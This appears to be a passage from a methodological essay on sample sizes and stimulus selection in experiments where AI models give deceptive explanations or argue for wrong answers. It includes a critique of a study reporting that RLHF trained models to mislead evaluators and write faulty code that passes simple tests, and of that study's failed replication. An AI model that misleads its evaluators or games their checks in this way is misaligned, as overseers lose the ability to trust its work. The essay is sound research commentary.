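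Danry and colleagues ranked these explanations by how close they were in meaning to the headline and how few of its words they repeated, and kept the highest-ranked ones. Each author then checked those for truth, following a professional fact-checker's instructions, and for logical validity. An explanation is logically valid if the verdict on the headline would have to be correct whenever the explanation was true. For example, "The Florida House did not pass a bill creating an election police force" is false, but it is a logically valid reason for calling the headline about that bill false.

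After discarding explanations whose truth did not match the headline's, the researchers dropped more at random until true and false explanations, and valid and invalid ones, were roughly balanced. That left 28 headlines with two explanations each. These 56 explanations were one in seven of the texts GPT-3 had written.

Danry and colleagues are wrong to write that the filter has no selection bias because it is automatic. Only the ranking was automatic, and an automatic rule that favours some texts is still selecting. Their better defence is that a propagandist would also pick the best texts (discussed in the next section).

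The researchers dropped texts at random to reach proportions they had chosen. Of the 28 deceptive explanations, 14 are valid and 14 invalid, and nothing suggests that GPT-3 produces them in that ratio. If valid explanations persuade better, the average effect depends on the ratio the researchers chose.

The headlines also overlap in subject. Eleven of the 28 name Joe Biden, so readers' opinions of him could affect their response to more than a third of the set. The filter also let some very weak explanations through. For example, the explanation for a false story about Michelle Obama filing for divorce is a quotation about the campaign trail that never mentions a divorce.

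The selected explanations represent a fairly narrow population: GPT-3's explanations of American political headlines from around 2022, chosen for relevance, half with valid reasoning and half with invalid reasoning. A claim about AI-generated explanations in general goes well beyond that population.

### Counting ratings and counting items

Papers of this kind usually emphasize the number of ratings. An earlier experiment, described on MIT Media Lab's *deceptive ai systems* page, collected 1,792 judgments from 128 participants but used only 14 headlines. The headline half of the 2024 experiment collected 11,780 ratings of 28 headlines.

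The relevant sample size depends on the question. Testing whether people who score higher on a test of reflective thinking resist deception requires comparing readers, and 589 readers is a decent sample for that. Danry and colleagues found no significant protection. They also report that longer deceptive explanations were less persuasive on true headlines (p = 0.004), but this result depends on differences between texts. The regression has thousands of ratings but at most 17 different lengths, because there are 17 true headlines, each with one deceptive explanation.

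### What the analysis assumed

In their methods section, Danry and colleagues write that they used ordinary least squares regression and assumed independent errors. Taken literally, this treats 20 ratings by one person as if they came from 20 people, and 400 ratings of one headline as if they were of 400 different headlines. Accounting for the repeated ratings would change the standard errors and p values but not the averages in the table above.

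However, the notes under the regression tables describe standard errors clustered by participant and by headline, which is better because it allows ratings from the same reader, or of the same headline, to err in the same direction. The size of the reported errors confirms that the researchers did this. For example, the gap in belief between true and false headlines after a bare honest verdict rests on about 2,900 ratings. If those ratings were independent, the standard error would be about 0.04, but the table reports 0.14, which is what about 270 independent ratings would give.

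Clustering the standard errors also weakens the evidence that explanations have an extra effect on false headlines. The clustered standard error is 0.12, which gives a p value of 0.009. With independent errors, the standard error would have been 0.07 and the p value about one in a million. Even 0.009 is a little too low, because it is calculated as if the sample of headlines were large. A t distribution that accounts for there being only 11 false headlines gives about 0.02.

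The clustered errors also allow a rough estimate of the item spread, which few studies report. For false headlines with explanations, the shift has a standard error of 0.14. Noise in single ratings and differences between readers would alone produce a standard error of about 0.05. Subtracting the squares and taking the square root leaves 0.13 for the headlines. Multiplying that by the square root of 11, for the 11 headlines, gives an item spread of about 0.43, or 11 points out of 100. The same arithmetic gives about 7 points for bare verdicts, so the 8 points assumed in the previous section's worked example was a sensible guess. With so few headlines, though, the estimate is very imprecise, and the true spread for false headlines with explanations could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 19 points.

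### Which findings rest on a handful of texts

With unlimited readers, the standard error is the item spread divided by the square root of the number of items. From this, one can calculate how large the item spread could be before each finding stopped being significant.

| Comparison (headlines only) | Deceptive texts involved | Estimate, in points out of 100 | Largest item spread at which it stays significant |
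|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive against honest explanation, false headlines | 11 | 26 | 38 |
| Added by the explanation, false headlines | 11 | 8 | 12 |
| Added by the explanation, true headlines | 17 | 10 | 19 |
| Valid against invalid deceptive explanation, false headlines | 4 against 7 | 9 | 6 |

The main finding is safe because a few items are enough when the effect is this large. An item spread of 38 points would mean that deceptive explanations backfired badly on many headlines, and nothing in the data suggests that.

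The added effect of explanations is weaker but reasonably robust. The same headlines appear with and without explanations, so only variation in the added effect across headlines matters. The clustered standard error implies a spread of about 8 points, which is below the limit of 12.

Danry and colleagues report that invalid deceptive explanations were less effective on false headlines (coefficient −0.35, p = 0.02), and conclude that teaching people logic would help protect them. Valid and invalid texts are balanced across all 28 headlines, but not among the 11 false ones, where four deceptive explanations are valid and seven are not. If the item spread is anywhere near 11 points, a difference of 9 points between four texts and seven others could easily be chance. Clustered standard errors offer little protection, because they tend to be too small with so few clusters.

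The two groups also concern different headlines. The valid group includes one about Elon Musk offering to buy Facebook and then delete it, and the invalid group includes one about Dick Cheney being hanged at Guantánamo Bay. People may have resisted the second story because it is absurd, regardless of the explanation's logic. Comparing deceptive with honest explanations removes some of this difference, but the honest explanations also vary in validity, and not in the same pattern as the deceptive ones. This is the same problem as in the sunscreen and pension example, with a few more texts on each side.

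There are two further reasons for caution. First, the −0.35 measures the gap between valid and invalid deceptive explanations relative to the corresponding gap among honest ones. Among deceptive explanations alone, the coefficients put valid ones only 0.23 ahead of invalid ones, or 6 points. Second, Danry and colleagues describe the analysis as limited to readers who saw explanations, but the table lists 11,780 observations, which is every headline rating. If that number is right, about half of the ratings came from people who never saw the explanation whose logic was being tested.

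If the item spread is 11 points and the difference is 9, a proper test with separate headlines would need about 25 valid and 25 invalid texts, even with unlimited readers. It would be more efficient to write a valid and an invalid explanation for the same headline and show each to different readers, so that the headline's absurdity affects both equally.

### The published version and the open data

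*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) is the version of the experiment published at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. It keeps the preprint's regression, headline coefficients and sentence about independent errors. It drops the preprint's mistaken statement that invalid explanations increased belief in false headlines; the coefficient showed a decrease.

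The larger change is that the abstract and results of the published version cover only the 589 headline readers. They leave out the trivia half, the only part in which the researchers tested their finding on a different kind of statement. The extra effect of explanations did not appear there. Someone who reads only the published results will think the finding is more general than the full experiment suggests. In the new limitations section, the researchers call for more natural settings, other models and longer studies, but they do not mention the number of headlines.

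The ratings, explanations and code are public in MIT Media Lab's *mitmedialab/deceptive-AI* release and elsewhere, so anyone can redo the analysis. Fitting the mixed model from the previous section, with a slope for items, would give a direct estimate to replace the rough one of 11 points.

### Newer models that argue for wrong answers

GPT-3 is obsolete, and AI output now rarely reaches people as a single fixed sentence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.5 and later GPT-5 as an adviser that chats with the reader for up to five minutes and argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong. They wrote 30 questions with two possible answers each, mostly physics, probability and logic puzzles. One is whether a helium balloon in an accelerating car moves forwards or backwards.

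Each participant first answered every question, then discussed five of them with the adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser built up a record of being right or wrong. The main tests concern the fifth, in which the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

Participants became warier of an adviser with a bad record only when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, in the second experiment, an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four persuaded 89 per cent of participants in the final conversation, against 90 per cent for one that had always been right. In the third experiment, participants started out correct and on average 95 per cent confident, but without feedback the consistently wrong adviser still talked 48 per cent of them out of the right answer.

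The third experiment also nearly repeats the comparison between explanations and bare verdicts. Some participants got only a message stating which answer was correct, with no argument. These hints succeeded 17 per cent of the time and moved confidence by 20 points, compared with 42 per cent and 39 points for conversations. Argument therefore added a lot on factual puzzles, whereas GPT-3's explanations had added nothing on trivia. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since a conversation can answer objections, unlike a fixed explanation.

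The newer study, though, is no larger than the old one when measured by items. Jones and colleagues chose each participant's questions based on that person's answers and confidence, so some questions came up far more often than others. In the second experiment, 31 of the 127 final conversations were about the same question, whether both coasts of Ireland are visible from a plane. The last column below, calculated from the published counts, gives the number of equally used questions that would average out differences between questions as well as the actual set did.

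| Experiment | AI model | Participants who received advice | Questions in the set | Effective number of questions in final conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with feedback | GPT-4.5 | 123 | 30 | 13 |
| 2, no feedback | GPT-4.5 | 128 | 30 | 11 |
| 3, with and without feedback | GPT-4.5 | 420 | 30 | 15 |
| 4, AI and human advisers | GPT-5 | 263 | 24 | 21 |

The fourth experiment had 386 participants in all, but 123 of them played the part of human advisers.

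The analysis improves on ordinary least squares, but most tests use mixed models with random intercepts for questions and no random slopes, even though the effects differ between questions. When Jones and colleagues pooled conversations from all four experiments, they found that AI advisers were more successful when arguing for the truth (81 per cent) than for a falsehood (71 per cent; p = 0.011). But the advantage varied widely between questions and reversed for some. For example, people resisted the true claim that 0.999... equals 1 more than they resisted its denial.

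The omission matters less here than in the earlier simulations, because each question has only about two dozen of these conversations and their results vary widely. But if the advantage of truth varied between questions with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (an assumed figure), the pooled test would have a false-positive rate of about 13 per cent instead of 5, even with all 30 questions used equally. The p value of 0.011 may therefore overstate the evidence. The difference between conversations and bare hints is much less likely to be a false positive, because it is nearly six standard errors from zero.

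The choice of questions also affects the results of this study. Jones and colleagues designed the questions so that people would often get them wrong and feel unsure, and 90 students who tried them averaged 47 per cent. Before the fourth experiment, they removed the six questions on which the AI had most often abandoned its assigned answer. On one of these, about a sourdough starter that doubles daily, GPT-4.5 had done so in 54 per cent of the conversations in which it was assigned the wrong answer. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 never abandoned its assigned answer. The newer model probably explains some of that, but the removed questions were also the ones on which a falsehood was hardest to defend.

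Jones and colleagues expect their results to hold for similar science and reasoning questions, but leave open whether they hold for politics or ethics, where people have stronger commitments. They also decline to generalise from one model per experiment to all language models. Whether results hold across models matters most for the political headlines, which have so far been tested only with GPT-3's explanations.

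## Whether AI answers should be drawn at random or chosen by design

Danry and colleagues kept 56 of 400 explanations, and Jones and colleagues wrote puzzles that people were likely to get wrong. Neither set was a random sample, yet a mixed model treats its items as random draws from a larger population. Some methodologists want researchers to draw their items at random, so that the model's assumption is true. Others prefer a few items, chosen carefully and for stated reasons.

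### The case for random sampling

When a researcher draws AI answers at random from a list, the estimated average applies to the whole list, including the answers nobody read. An average from hand-picked answers applies instead to the kind of answer the researcher tends to pick, which is much harder to describe.

Yarkoni (2022), in *The generalizability crisis*, argued that psychologists routinely treat participants as random but seldom treat stimuli, tasks or research sites that way, even when they clearly intend to generalise over them. This inflates false-positive rates and often leads to sweeping conclusions.

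AI answers are easier to sample than most stimuli, because companies log the questions people ask and a model can answer as many of them as the researcher likes. A chatbot company could define its population as every factual question that users asked in one month and draw 200 at random. If it draws from all messages, a question that 10,000 people asked is 10,000 times as likely to be picked as one that a single person asked, and the result describes what users typically encounter. The company could instead remove duplicates before drawing, so that every distinct question has the same chance and the result describes the range of things people ask.

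*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which examines language models as stand-ins for human participants, allows researchers to sample scenarios with unequal probabilities, provided that the sample's expected average matches the average over the whole target population. Suppose a tenth of the logged questions are medical, but the researcher makes half the sample medical to study them closely. If misleading answers shift beliefs by 8 points on medical questions and 2 on the rest, the plain average of the sample is 5 points. The average for the log is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6 points, so the researcher has to weight the questions by their share of the log. Weighting reduces precision, so a sample with 100 questions of each kind gives an estimate about as precise as one from 120 questions drawn in proportion to the log.

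A researcher studying deliberate deception can take only the questions from a log. The researcher still has to write the instruction to mislead, and the result holds for that instruction. In a study of accidental errors, the answers can come from the log too, but most of them will be correct. If one in 20 is false, the researcher has to check about 4,000 answers to find 200 false ones.

### Repeated runs of one model

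Running a model many times on the same prompt also gives a random sample. Haase and colleagues treat such reruns as a random factor, but reruns sample only the texts that one prompt can produce.

Suppose the item spread is 8 points, so the variance is 64. Differences between questions account for 48 of this, and differences between texts for the same question account for the other 16. With 200 questions and one text each, the items contribute 0.6 points to the standard error. Using the same number of texts but only ten questions, with 20 texts each, raises that contribution to 2.2 points.

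A study of fake photographs shows how little variety a model can produce. Simonsohn (2025), in *LinkedOut*, reanalysed an experiment on racial discrimination in which economists created about 400 LinkedIn profiles of fictitious young men and sent more than 30,000 requests to connect. An image model produced the faces, and an editing algorithm gave each one a twin of the other race, making 197 pairs. People accepted requests from the White profiles more often, by 3 percentage points on average. The gap for single pairs ranged from 25 points in favour of the White photo to 17 in favour of the Black one, which is roughly the range that chance alone would produce if the true gap were 3 points in every pair.

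Simonsohn expected some of the 197 men to happen to look more trustworthy or attractive than others, then looked at the photos with the most extreme results. The faces were so alike that the photos could almost have been of just one White man and one Black man. Evsyukova, Mill and Rusche (2025), in *Reply to Data Colada [128]*, agree that too little variation can weaken a study, but say the criticism doesn't affect their results or how to interpret them.

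The same thing could easily happen with text. If a researcher runs one prompt about sunscreen 200 times, the answers may all make the same argument in slightly different words. A mixed model would then give a small item spread and a narrow margin of error. Both would be correct for that prompt but almost useless for predicting results on other questions.

### Picking the strongest answers

A published commentary on Yarkoni's paper raised the more basic objection that researchers pick material that suits their hypothesis, and a mixed model cannot correct for that. The model can only estimate how much the chosen items vary, because the data don't include the items the researcher left out.

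A calculation shows roughly how large the bias can be. Suppose a researcher has misleading answers to 50 questions, each paired with an honest answer, and wants to keep the five that mislead most. We assume the true shifts average 3 points with an item spread of 8. A pilot with 40 readers per question and a residual of 25 points measures each shift with a standard error of about 8 points. Real differences and noise each contribute a variance of about 64, so the measured shifts have a standard deviation of about 11.3.

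The top five of 50 draws from a bell curve lie, on average, 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. In the pilot, the five chosen answers will have an average measured shift of about 3 + 1.7 × 11.3 = 22 points. Only half of the variance in measured shifts comes from real differences between answers, so only half of the five answers' lead over the mean is real, and their true average shift is about 13 points.

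The researcher now runs the main experiment with these five answers and 1,000 new readers. Chance differences among the pilot's readers no longer inflate the result, so it comes out near 13 points. The analysis treats the items as random, and a typical 95 per cent interval runs from about 5 to 20 points, which excludes the true average of 3 for the 50 answers. If that true average were zero, the chosen five would still average about 10 points, and a typical interval would run from 2 to 17. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that AI answers mislead people on average, despite using the right statistical model and plenty of readers.

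| Assumptions (average shift of 3 points in each case) | Pilot result for the chosen five | True average of the chosen five |
|---|---|---|
| No real differences between answers, 40 readers per question | 17 | 3 |
| Item spread of 8, 40 readers per question | 22 | 13 |
| Item spread of 8, unlimited readers | 17 | 17 |

Retesting the five answers on new readers corrects the pilot result but doesn't make the answers more typical. A larger pilot makes them less typical, because it is better at finding the extremes. Researchers can also select atypical answers without a pilot, by reading 50 and keeping the ones that seem convincing. Danry and colleagues filtered GPT-3's explanations for relevance, not measured effect, so nobody knows how far the filter raised their estimates, if at all.

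### Choosing a few answers by a stated procedure

One response to this problem is to insist on random draws. In *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis (2025) agree that psychologists usually choose stimuli in an unsystematic, undocumented way that nobody could reproduce. But they want researchers to choose stimuli better, and for a different purpose, rather than draw them at random.

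Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, distinguishes external validity (whether a result would hold for stimuli the researcher didn't use) from internal validity (whether the chosen stimuli had their effect for the hypothesized reason). Methodologists since Coleman and Clark have concentrated on external validity and therefore asked for dozens or hundreds of stimuli. Simonsohn argues that five to ten can be more than enough in many situations if the aim is internal validity. How the researcher chose the stimuli, and whether they produce similar effects, then matters more than the average effect.

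The procedure, called Mix-and-Match, is a form of stratified sampling. The researcher divides the possible stimuli into groups and selects some from each, using rules that someone else could follow. A disclosure form published with the study records how the researcher designed it.

A researcher studying misleading AI answers might take five subjects (health, money, politics, science and history) and split each into questions on which most people already have an opinion and questions on which they don't, making ten groups. The rule could be to take the first question in a public list that fits each group, have one named model write a misleading and an honest answer, and rewrite any pair whose lengths differ by more than a tenth. If the misleading answers work in all ten groups, the effect can't be due to length or to something peculiar to health questions.

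Careful matching has risks too. In *Stimulus Selection As a Researcher Degree of Freedom*, Strand, Liben-Nowell and colleagues (2018) used data on how people recognise spoken words to examine the common practice of splitting words into "low" and "high" groups on a continuous property, matching the groups on other properties, and comparing them with a t test. They found that this can lead to wrong conclusions. Researchers can usually build a matched set in many ways, so they should fix the rule before they see any results.

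### Reading a stimulus plot

Simonsohn and colleagues pair this procedure with a graph called the *stimulus plot*. One panel shows the two condition means for each stimulus. The other shows the differences between those means, sorted by size, next to a line for the differences that chance would produce if every stimulus had the same true effect.

That line slopes because some stimuli will come out ahead by luck even when all of them are equally effective, and it shows how far ahead luck alone would put them. Simonsohn compares this to five people who each flip 20 fair coins. On average, the highest of the five scores will be between 12 and 13 heads and the lowest between 7 and 8.

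One of Simonsohn's examples is a study of whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing if it was intentional. The study used 20 pairs of short stories and reported only the overall means, 2.55 for one version and 3.20 for the other (p < 0.001). In the plot, 11 of the 20 pairs have a significant effect individually, and nearly half show little or no effect. The largest effect comes from a story about a man who cuts himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that readers wanted to get him help, which has nothing to do with punishing wrongdoing. The smallest effect comes from a story about a woman who surprises her husband with opera tickets, which is hardly wrong. Simonsohn says these explanations are guesses, but a follow-up study could test them.

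An average near zero can also hide large effects. In another study, 105 undergraduates chose partners for a task from photographs of people in expansive or constricted poses. The researchers concluded that pose made no difference for Black partners, whom students chose 23 per cent of the time in one pose and 22 per cent in the other. But students chose one of these men 47 per cent of the time in a constricted pose and 13 per cent in an expansive one. Pose had a statistically significant effect for about half of the Black partners when each was analysed individually, with the expansive pose helping some and hurting others. Some misleading AI answers could likewise persuade readers while others backfire.

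The six invented questions from the start can be shown in a small stimulus plot. Suppose 100 readers see each version, which gives each shift a standard error of 2.8 points, and the measured shifts equal the true ones.

| Question, sorted by shift | Measured shift | Expected if every true shift were 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +14 | +6.6 |
| 2 | +9 | +4.8 |
| 3 | +1 | +3.6 |
| 4 | 0 | +2.4 |
| 5 | −2 | +1.2 |
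| 6 | −4 | −0.6 |

The top two answers are well above the line, so these questions probably do differ. The researcher should now reread those two answers to look for possible causes, which can't be found from the average of 3 points alone. If both cite an invented university study and the other four don't, the next experiment could add a fake citation to some answers and leave it out of others. If both are twice as long as their honest counterparts, length may be the real cause.

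A free R package can draw a plot like this with one line of code, but the plot needs many readers per question. The earlier plan, with 200 questions and 380 readers, has far too few. Even if every true shift were 3, the measured shifts would run from about −28 to +34. The researcher would learn little from rereading the answers at the top of the plot, because many of them would be there by chance.

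### Replies from the defenders of large samples

Defenders of large samples can accept the plot and still reject the small numbers. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that researchers should sample stimuli by the same criteria as participants. Volunteers in online experiments aren't a random sample of humanity, yet nobody proposes replacing them with a few carefully chosen people, so this is a reasonable answer to the complaint that stimuli are never random either.

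Ten items are also too few to detect a small average shift reliably. If the item spread is 8 points, ten items give 80 per cent power only when the average shift is about 8 points or more, even with unlimited readers. Ten items also give a poor estimate of the item spread, as a small pilot does. Clifford and Rainey (2025), in *The Limits (and Strengths) of Single-Topic Experiments*, consider this variation between topics worth knowing in its own right, and estimating it well takes many topics.

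Simonsohn also objects that mixed models assume, without reason, that true effects fall symmetrically around their mean. This matters less for the average than it may seem because, as Simonsohn acknowledges in a footnote, averages follow a bell curve even when the individual effects do not. But that holds only when enough effects are averaged, so lopsided effects are a bigger problem for a study with five items than for one with 100.

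The two approaches are easy to combine. A researcher can define groups as Simonsohn and colleagues propose, then draw questions at random within each group. The groups guarantee variety, which the 197 similar faces lacked, and the random draw stops the researcher from favouring answers that suit the hypothesis. The approaches conflict only over how to divide a fixed number of responses. A plot needs many readers per question, while a precise average needs many questions, so the choice depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

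### What each kind of claim requires

One well-tested answer is enough to support the weakest claim, that some AI answer can mislead people. The researcher also needs an honest answer to the same question, random assignment, and readers who played no part in choosing the answer. In the survey data that Clifford and Rainey use, responses have a standard deviation of 1.87 on a seven-point scale, or about 31 points out of 100. With that much variation, 300 readers who each see one version give 80 per cent power to detect a 10-point shift, while a 3-point shift would take about 3,400. Picking a strong answer is therefore sensible for this claim, and Clifford and Rainey recommend strong topics early in a research programme for this reason.

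A single answer can refute a developer's statement that a model never misleads anyone, or show that a safeguard can fail. It is also enough when everybody will see that stored answer. But it can't show which feature of the text misled readers, as Wells and Windschitl's argument about single stimuli implies, and it is a poor guide to whether answers to other questions would mislead them.

Clifford and Rainey calculated how often the 95 per cent interval from an experiment on one policy contains the average effect across policies. They used experiments in which people learn a party's position on a policy. The effect of this information varies between policies with a standard deviation of only 3 points out of 100. With 1,000 respondents, the interval contains the average 72 per cent of the time if the policy is chosen at random, and 67 per cent if the researcher deliberately picks one whose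 effect is one standard deviation above average. With 3,000 respondents, these figures fall to 51 and 25 per cent, because the interval narrows around the effect for that one policy. The effects of misleading answers probably vary more. If their standard deviation were 8 points, the interval from an experiment with 1,000 readers and one randomly chosen question would contain the average only about 36 per cent of the time.

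To claim that AI answers mislead people on average, a researcher needs a random sample of answers from a defined population, with weights if some questions were more likely to come up than others. Clifford and Rainey call this kind of design topic sampling. The researcher draws topics at random, runs the same experiment on each, and combines the results in a model that also estimates how much the effect varies between topics. The formula given earlier sets the minimum number of items. A single topic would at least reveal the direction of the effect if the direction were the same for every topic. Clifford and Rainey think this is reasonable to assume for many research problems, but it is risky for misleading answers, because some of them may backfire.

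The third kind of claim is that the worst answers mislead people by a given amount. To test it, the researcher has to specify what share of answers counts as the worst. A random sample needs about 59 answers for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from the worst 5 per cent, about 300 for the worst 1 per cent, and about 30,000 for the worst one in 10,000. To identify the worst answers in the sample, the researcher then has to screen it and retest the leading candidates on new readers. The retested figure will tend to be too low, because a noisy screen misses some of the worst answers. In the earlier calculation, the five chosen answers had a true average of 13 points, while the five that were really the worst averaged 17.

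Danry and colleagues defended their filter by arguing that a propagandist would also pick the best texts. That is a good reason to study selected answers, but researchers should then select them as a propagandist would. A researcher could draw 60 questions at random and have a model write 50 misleading answers to each. Someone with a propagandist's aims and budget would then pick one answer per question, and the researcher would test the 60 picks on new readers. The average shift would estimate what such a propagandist could achieve on questions of that kind, including ones not used in the study.

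## Small panels judging many answers

Researchers who study accidental errors don't have to pick persuasive answers, because any model's ordinary output contains mistakes. But they need people to judge hundreds of outputs, and they often give this work to a small panel whose members each judge many.

### Training on human approval

Companies commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people approve of wrong answers that look right, the model may learn to produce them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens when nobody instructs the model to mislead.

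In the first of two tasks, the model read a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), chose one of two answers and argued for it. An evaluator with access to the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a coding problem, and an evaluator, who could run tests, had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Thirty-five freelancers judged the answers and ten students judged the programs. Each task had 250 questions, with outputs from before and after RLHF. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model had written an output.

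Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model built for the task and the other with a reward model built from chatbot users' general preferences.

| Setting | Wrong judgments, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF | Evaluators who got worse | p value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% | 0.003 |
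| Question answering, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% | 0.003 |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% | 0.049 |

RLHF barely improved the models' correctness but raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points. In the first setting, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

These figures are not belief shifts. Evaluators did not report a belief before seeing the output, and the comparison is between two versions of a model, both of which were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The closest thing to a measure of misleading is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted. (Wen and colleagues call it the false positive rate, but it has nothing to do with false positives in a significance test.)

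The p values come from paired t tests on each evaluator's change in error rate, so the tests treat evaluators as a sample. They probably also account for much of the variation between questions. The study took about 150 hours of evaluators' time, roughly enough for one evaluator to judge each output once. If the work was divided that way, different evaluators judged different outputs, so the differences between evaluators include differences between questions.

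One judgment per output also limits precision. The rise from 40.8 to 48.2 per cent would have a standard error of roughly 4 points, so by itself it is only borderline significant. The smaller p value in the table may reflect judgments that Wen and colleagues had not yet reweighted, a step explained below. The evidence on wrong outputs is stronger, because those increases of 18 to 24 points would be about three standard errors from zero.

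### Advantages of ordinary output

Danry and colleagues kept one in seven of GPT-3's explanations. Wen and colleagues instead drew their questions at random and used whatever the models wrote, so nobody could pick out the more convincing errors. With 250 questions, one unusual question also has little effect on the average.

Wen and colleagues drew 200 of the 250 questions in equal numbers from cases where both versions of the model were right and cases where both were wrong. They drew the other 50 from cases where only one version was right. They then reweighted the judgments to match the full dataset, except when comparing how often people accepted wrong outputs. That comparison uses only the questions that both versions got wrong, which leaves about 100. Otherwise, the later model might seem more misleading just because it failed on different questions.

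The mix of right and wrong answers matters even more for some other measures, such as false trust, which *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the paper's experiment, people judged whether AI answers were correct, with or without various explanations. Explanations led people to accept more answers. False trust was highest with explanations that argued only for the answer and lowest with those that gave points for and against it.

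Suppose people accept 80 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. If half of all answers are wrong, false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is 33 per cent. If a tenth are wrong, it is 5 per cent, even though people accept wrong answers at the same rate. A figure for false trust therefore applies only to sets of answers with a similar error rate, and a researcher who uses equal numbers of right and wrong answers has to reweight the results to estimate false trust in everyday use.

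Even a random sample from a dataset gives results only for that dataset. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to check an AI's answer about a long story, a situation few chatbot users face. They expect their findings to extend to other kinds of questions because they think human weaknesses are the same everywhere, but they did not test this.

### What a small panel leaves out

A panel of ten can have habits that other evaluators don't share. In a pilot for the programming task, Wen and colleagues found that their evaluators mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore rewarded the model during training whenever its program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. After RLHF, the model wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests and were harder to read.

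This shows that a model can learn to get past people who check programs in that way. Professional reviewers who read the code line by line, or test it with large and unusual inputs, might catch more of the errors. Having the same ten students judge more programs would not test this.

The statistical evidence for this task is also weak. Nine of the ten students got worse, but the p value was 0.049, so the 95 per cent interval only just excludes zero. Replacing a single student could have made the result non-significant.

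Wen and colleagues also screened their evaluators. They hired 45 freelancers and kept 35, dropping people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed blindly with the model. They hired 20 students and kept 10, dropping those who cheated or were careless. Screening makes sense for a study of competent evaluators, but it affects the results. Someone who accepts every output will accept all the wrong ones both before and after RLHF, so they show no change. Removing such people lowers the share of wrong outputs accepted but probably raises the measured effect of RLHF.

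### A failed replication of the training result

This study used small models from 2023 that are long obsolete. A later replication also casts doubt on what caused the result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the original code for question answering with the general reward model. As in the original study, reward rose during training while accuracy fell somewhat. But they also found that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

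The code cut each story off after 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues checked the shortened stories with GPT-4o, which rated 86 to 88 per cent of them as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story. The model being trained could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and it was rewarded for sounding convincing.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and they no longer found reward hacking (a rise in reward while correctness falls). When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward hacking did not return. This is evidence against their statement that the missing text entirely explains the original result, because the newer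 model or its reasoning must also have made a difference.

Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argue that many companies cut off long texts in training, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates human raters who have no time to read it. They also stand by their claim that the deception was unintended. Companies with little computing power may cut off long texts, but a developer who noticed that this had made most questions unanswerable would surely fix it. Wen and colleagues' paper also presented the setup as standard practice without mentioning the shortened stories.

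Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming setting, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. So the evaluators' judgments are still evidence that, after RLHF, people accepted more wrong outputs from the models they judged. The evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect is much weaker.

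Adding questions or evaluators would not have revealed the flaw, because every output after RLHF in a given setting came from the same trained model. For a claim about RLHF in general, the sample is one model per setting.

### A panel of 47 and 29,140 ratings

A more recent study collected far more judgments per person. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, had 47 unpaid volunteers each rate answers from ten models to the same 62 questions, for 620 ratings per person and 29,140 in all. The work took each volunteer about 60 hours, typically spread over a month, and nobody dropped out.

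Each volunteer pasted every question into all ten chatbots and so rated a newly generated set of texts. This averages out a model's unusually good and bad answers. It also weakens the blinding, because the researchers hid the models' names only at the rating stage and some volunteers may have remembered which model wrote which text.

Volunteers in the study compared each AI answer with a reference answer written by experts and scored the match from 1 to 5. The study didn't measure whether the AI answers changed what the volunteers believed. Because they could see the experts' answer, their ratings also don't show whether the AI answer would have misled someone without it. An answer with a low score could still be right, as Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge, because an open question can have several good answers.

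On their scale, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 the worst possible, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 47.0 and Gemini 3 Flash 49.4, while the other eight models fell between 77.6 and 80.5. The gap of about 30 points between the two groups would hold up under almost any analysis. The 2.4-point gap between Claude and Gemini is a better test of the method. The two models did well on different questions, and the published figures imply that the gap between them varied across questions with a standard deviation of about 30 points. With 62 questions, that gives a standard error of nearly 4 points, so chance could easily explain the difference.

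Aledhari and colleagues also fitted a mixed model with only random intercepts to all 29,140 ratings. Judging by the published variance shares, the standard error of the same gap under that model would be about 0.3 points, which would make a difference of 2.4 points look almost certain to be real. Their main comparisons avoid this problem by using one average per question.

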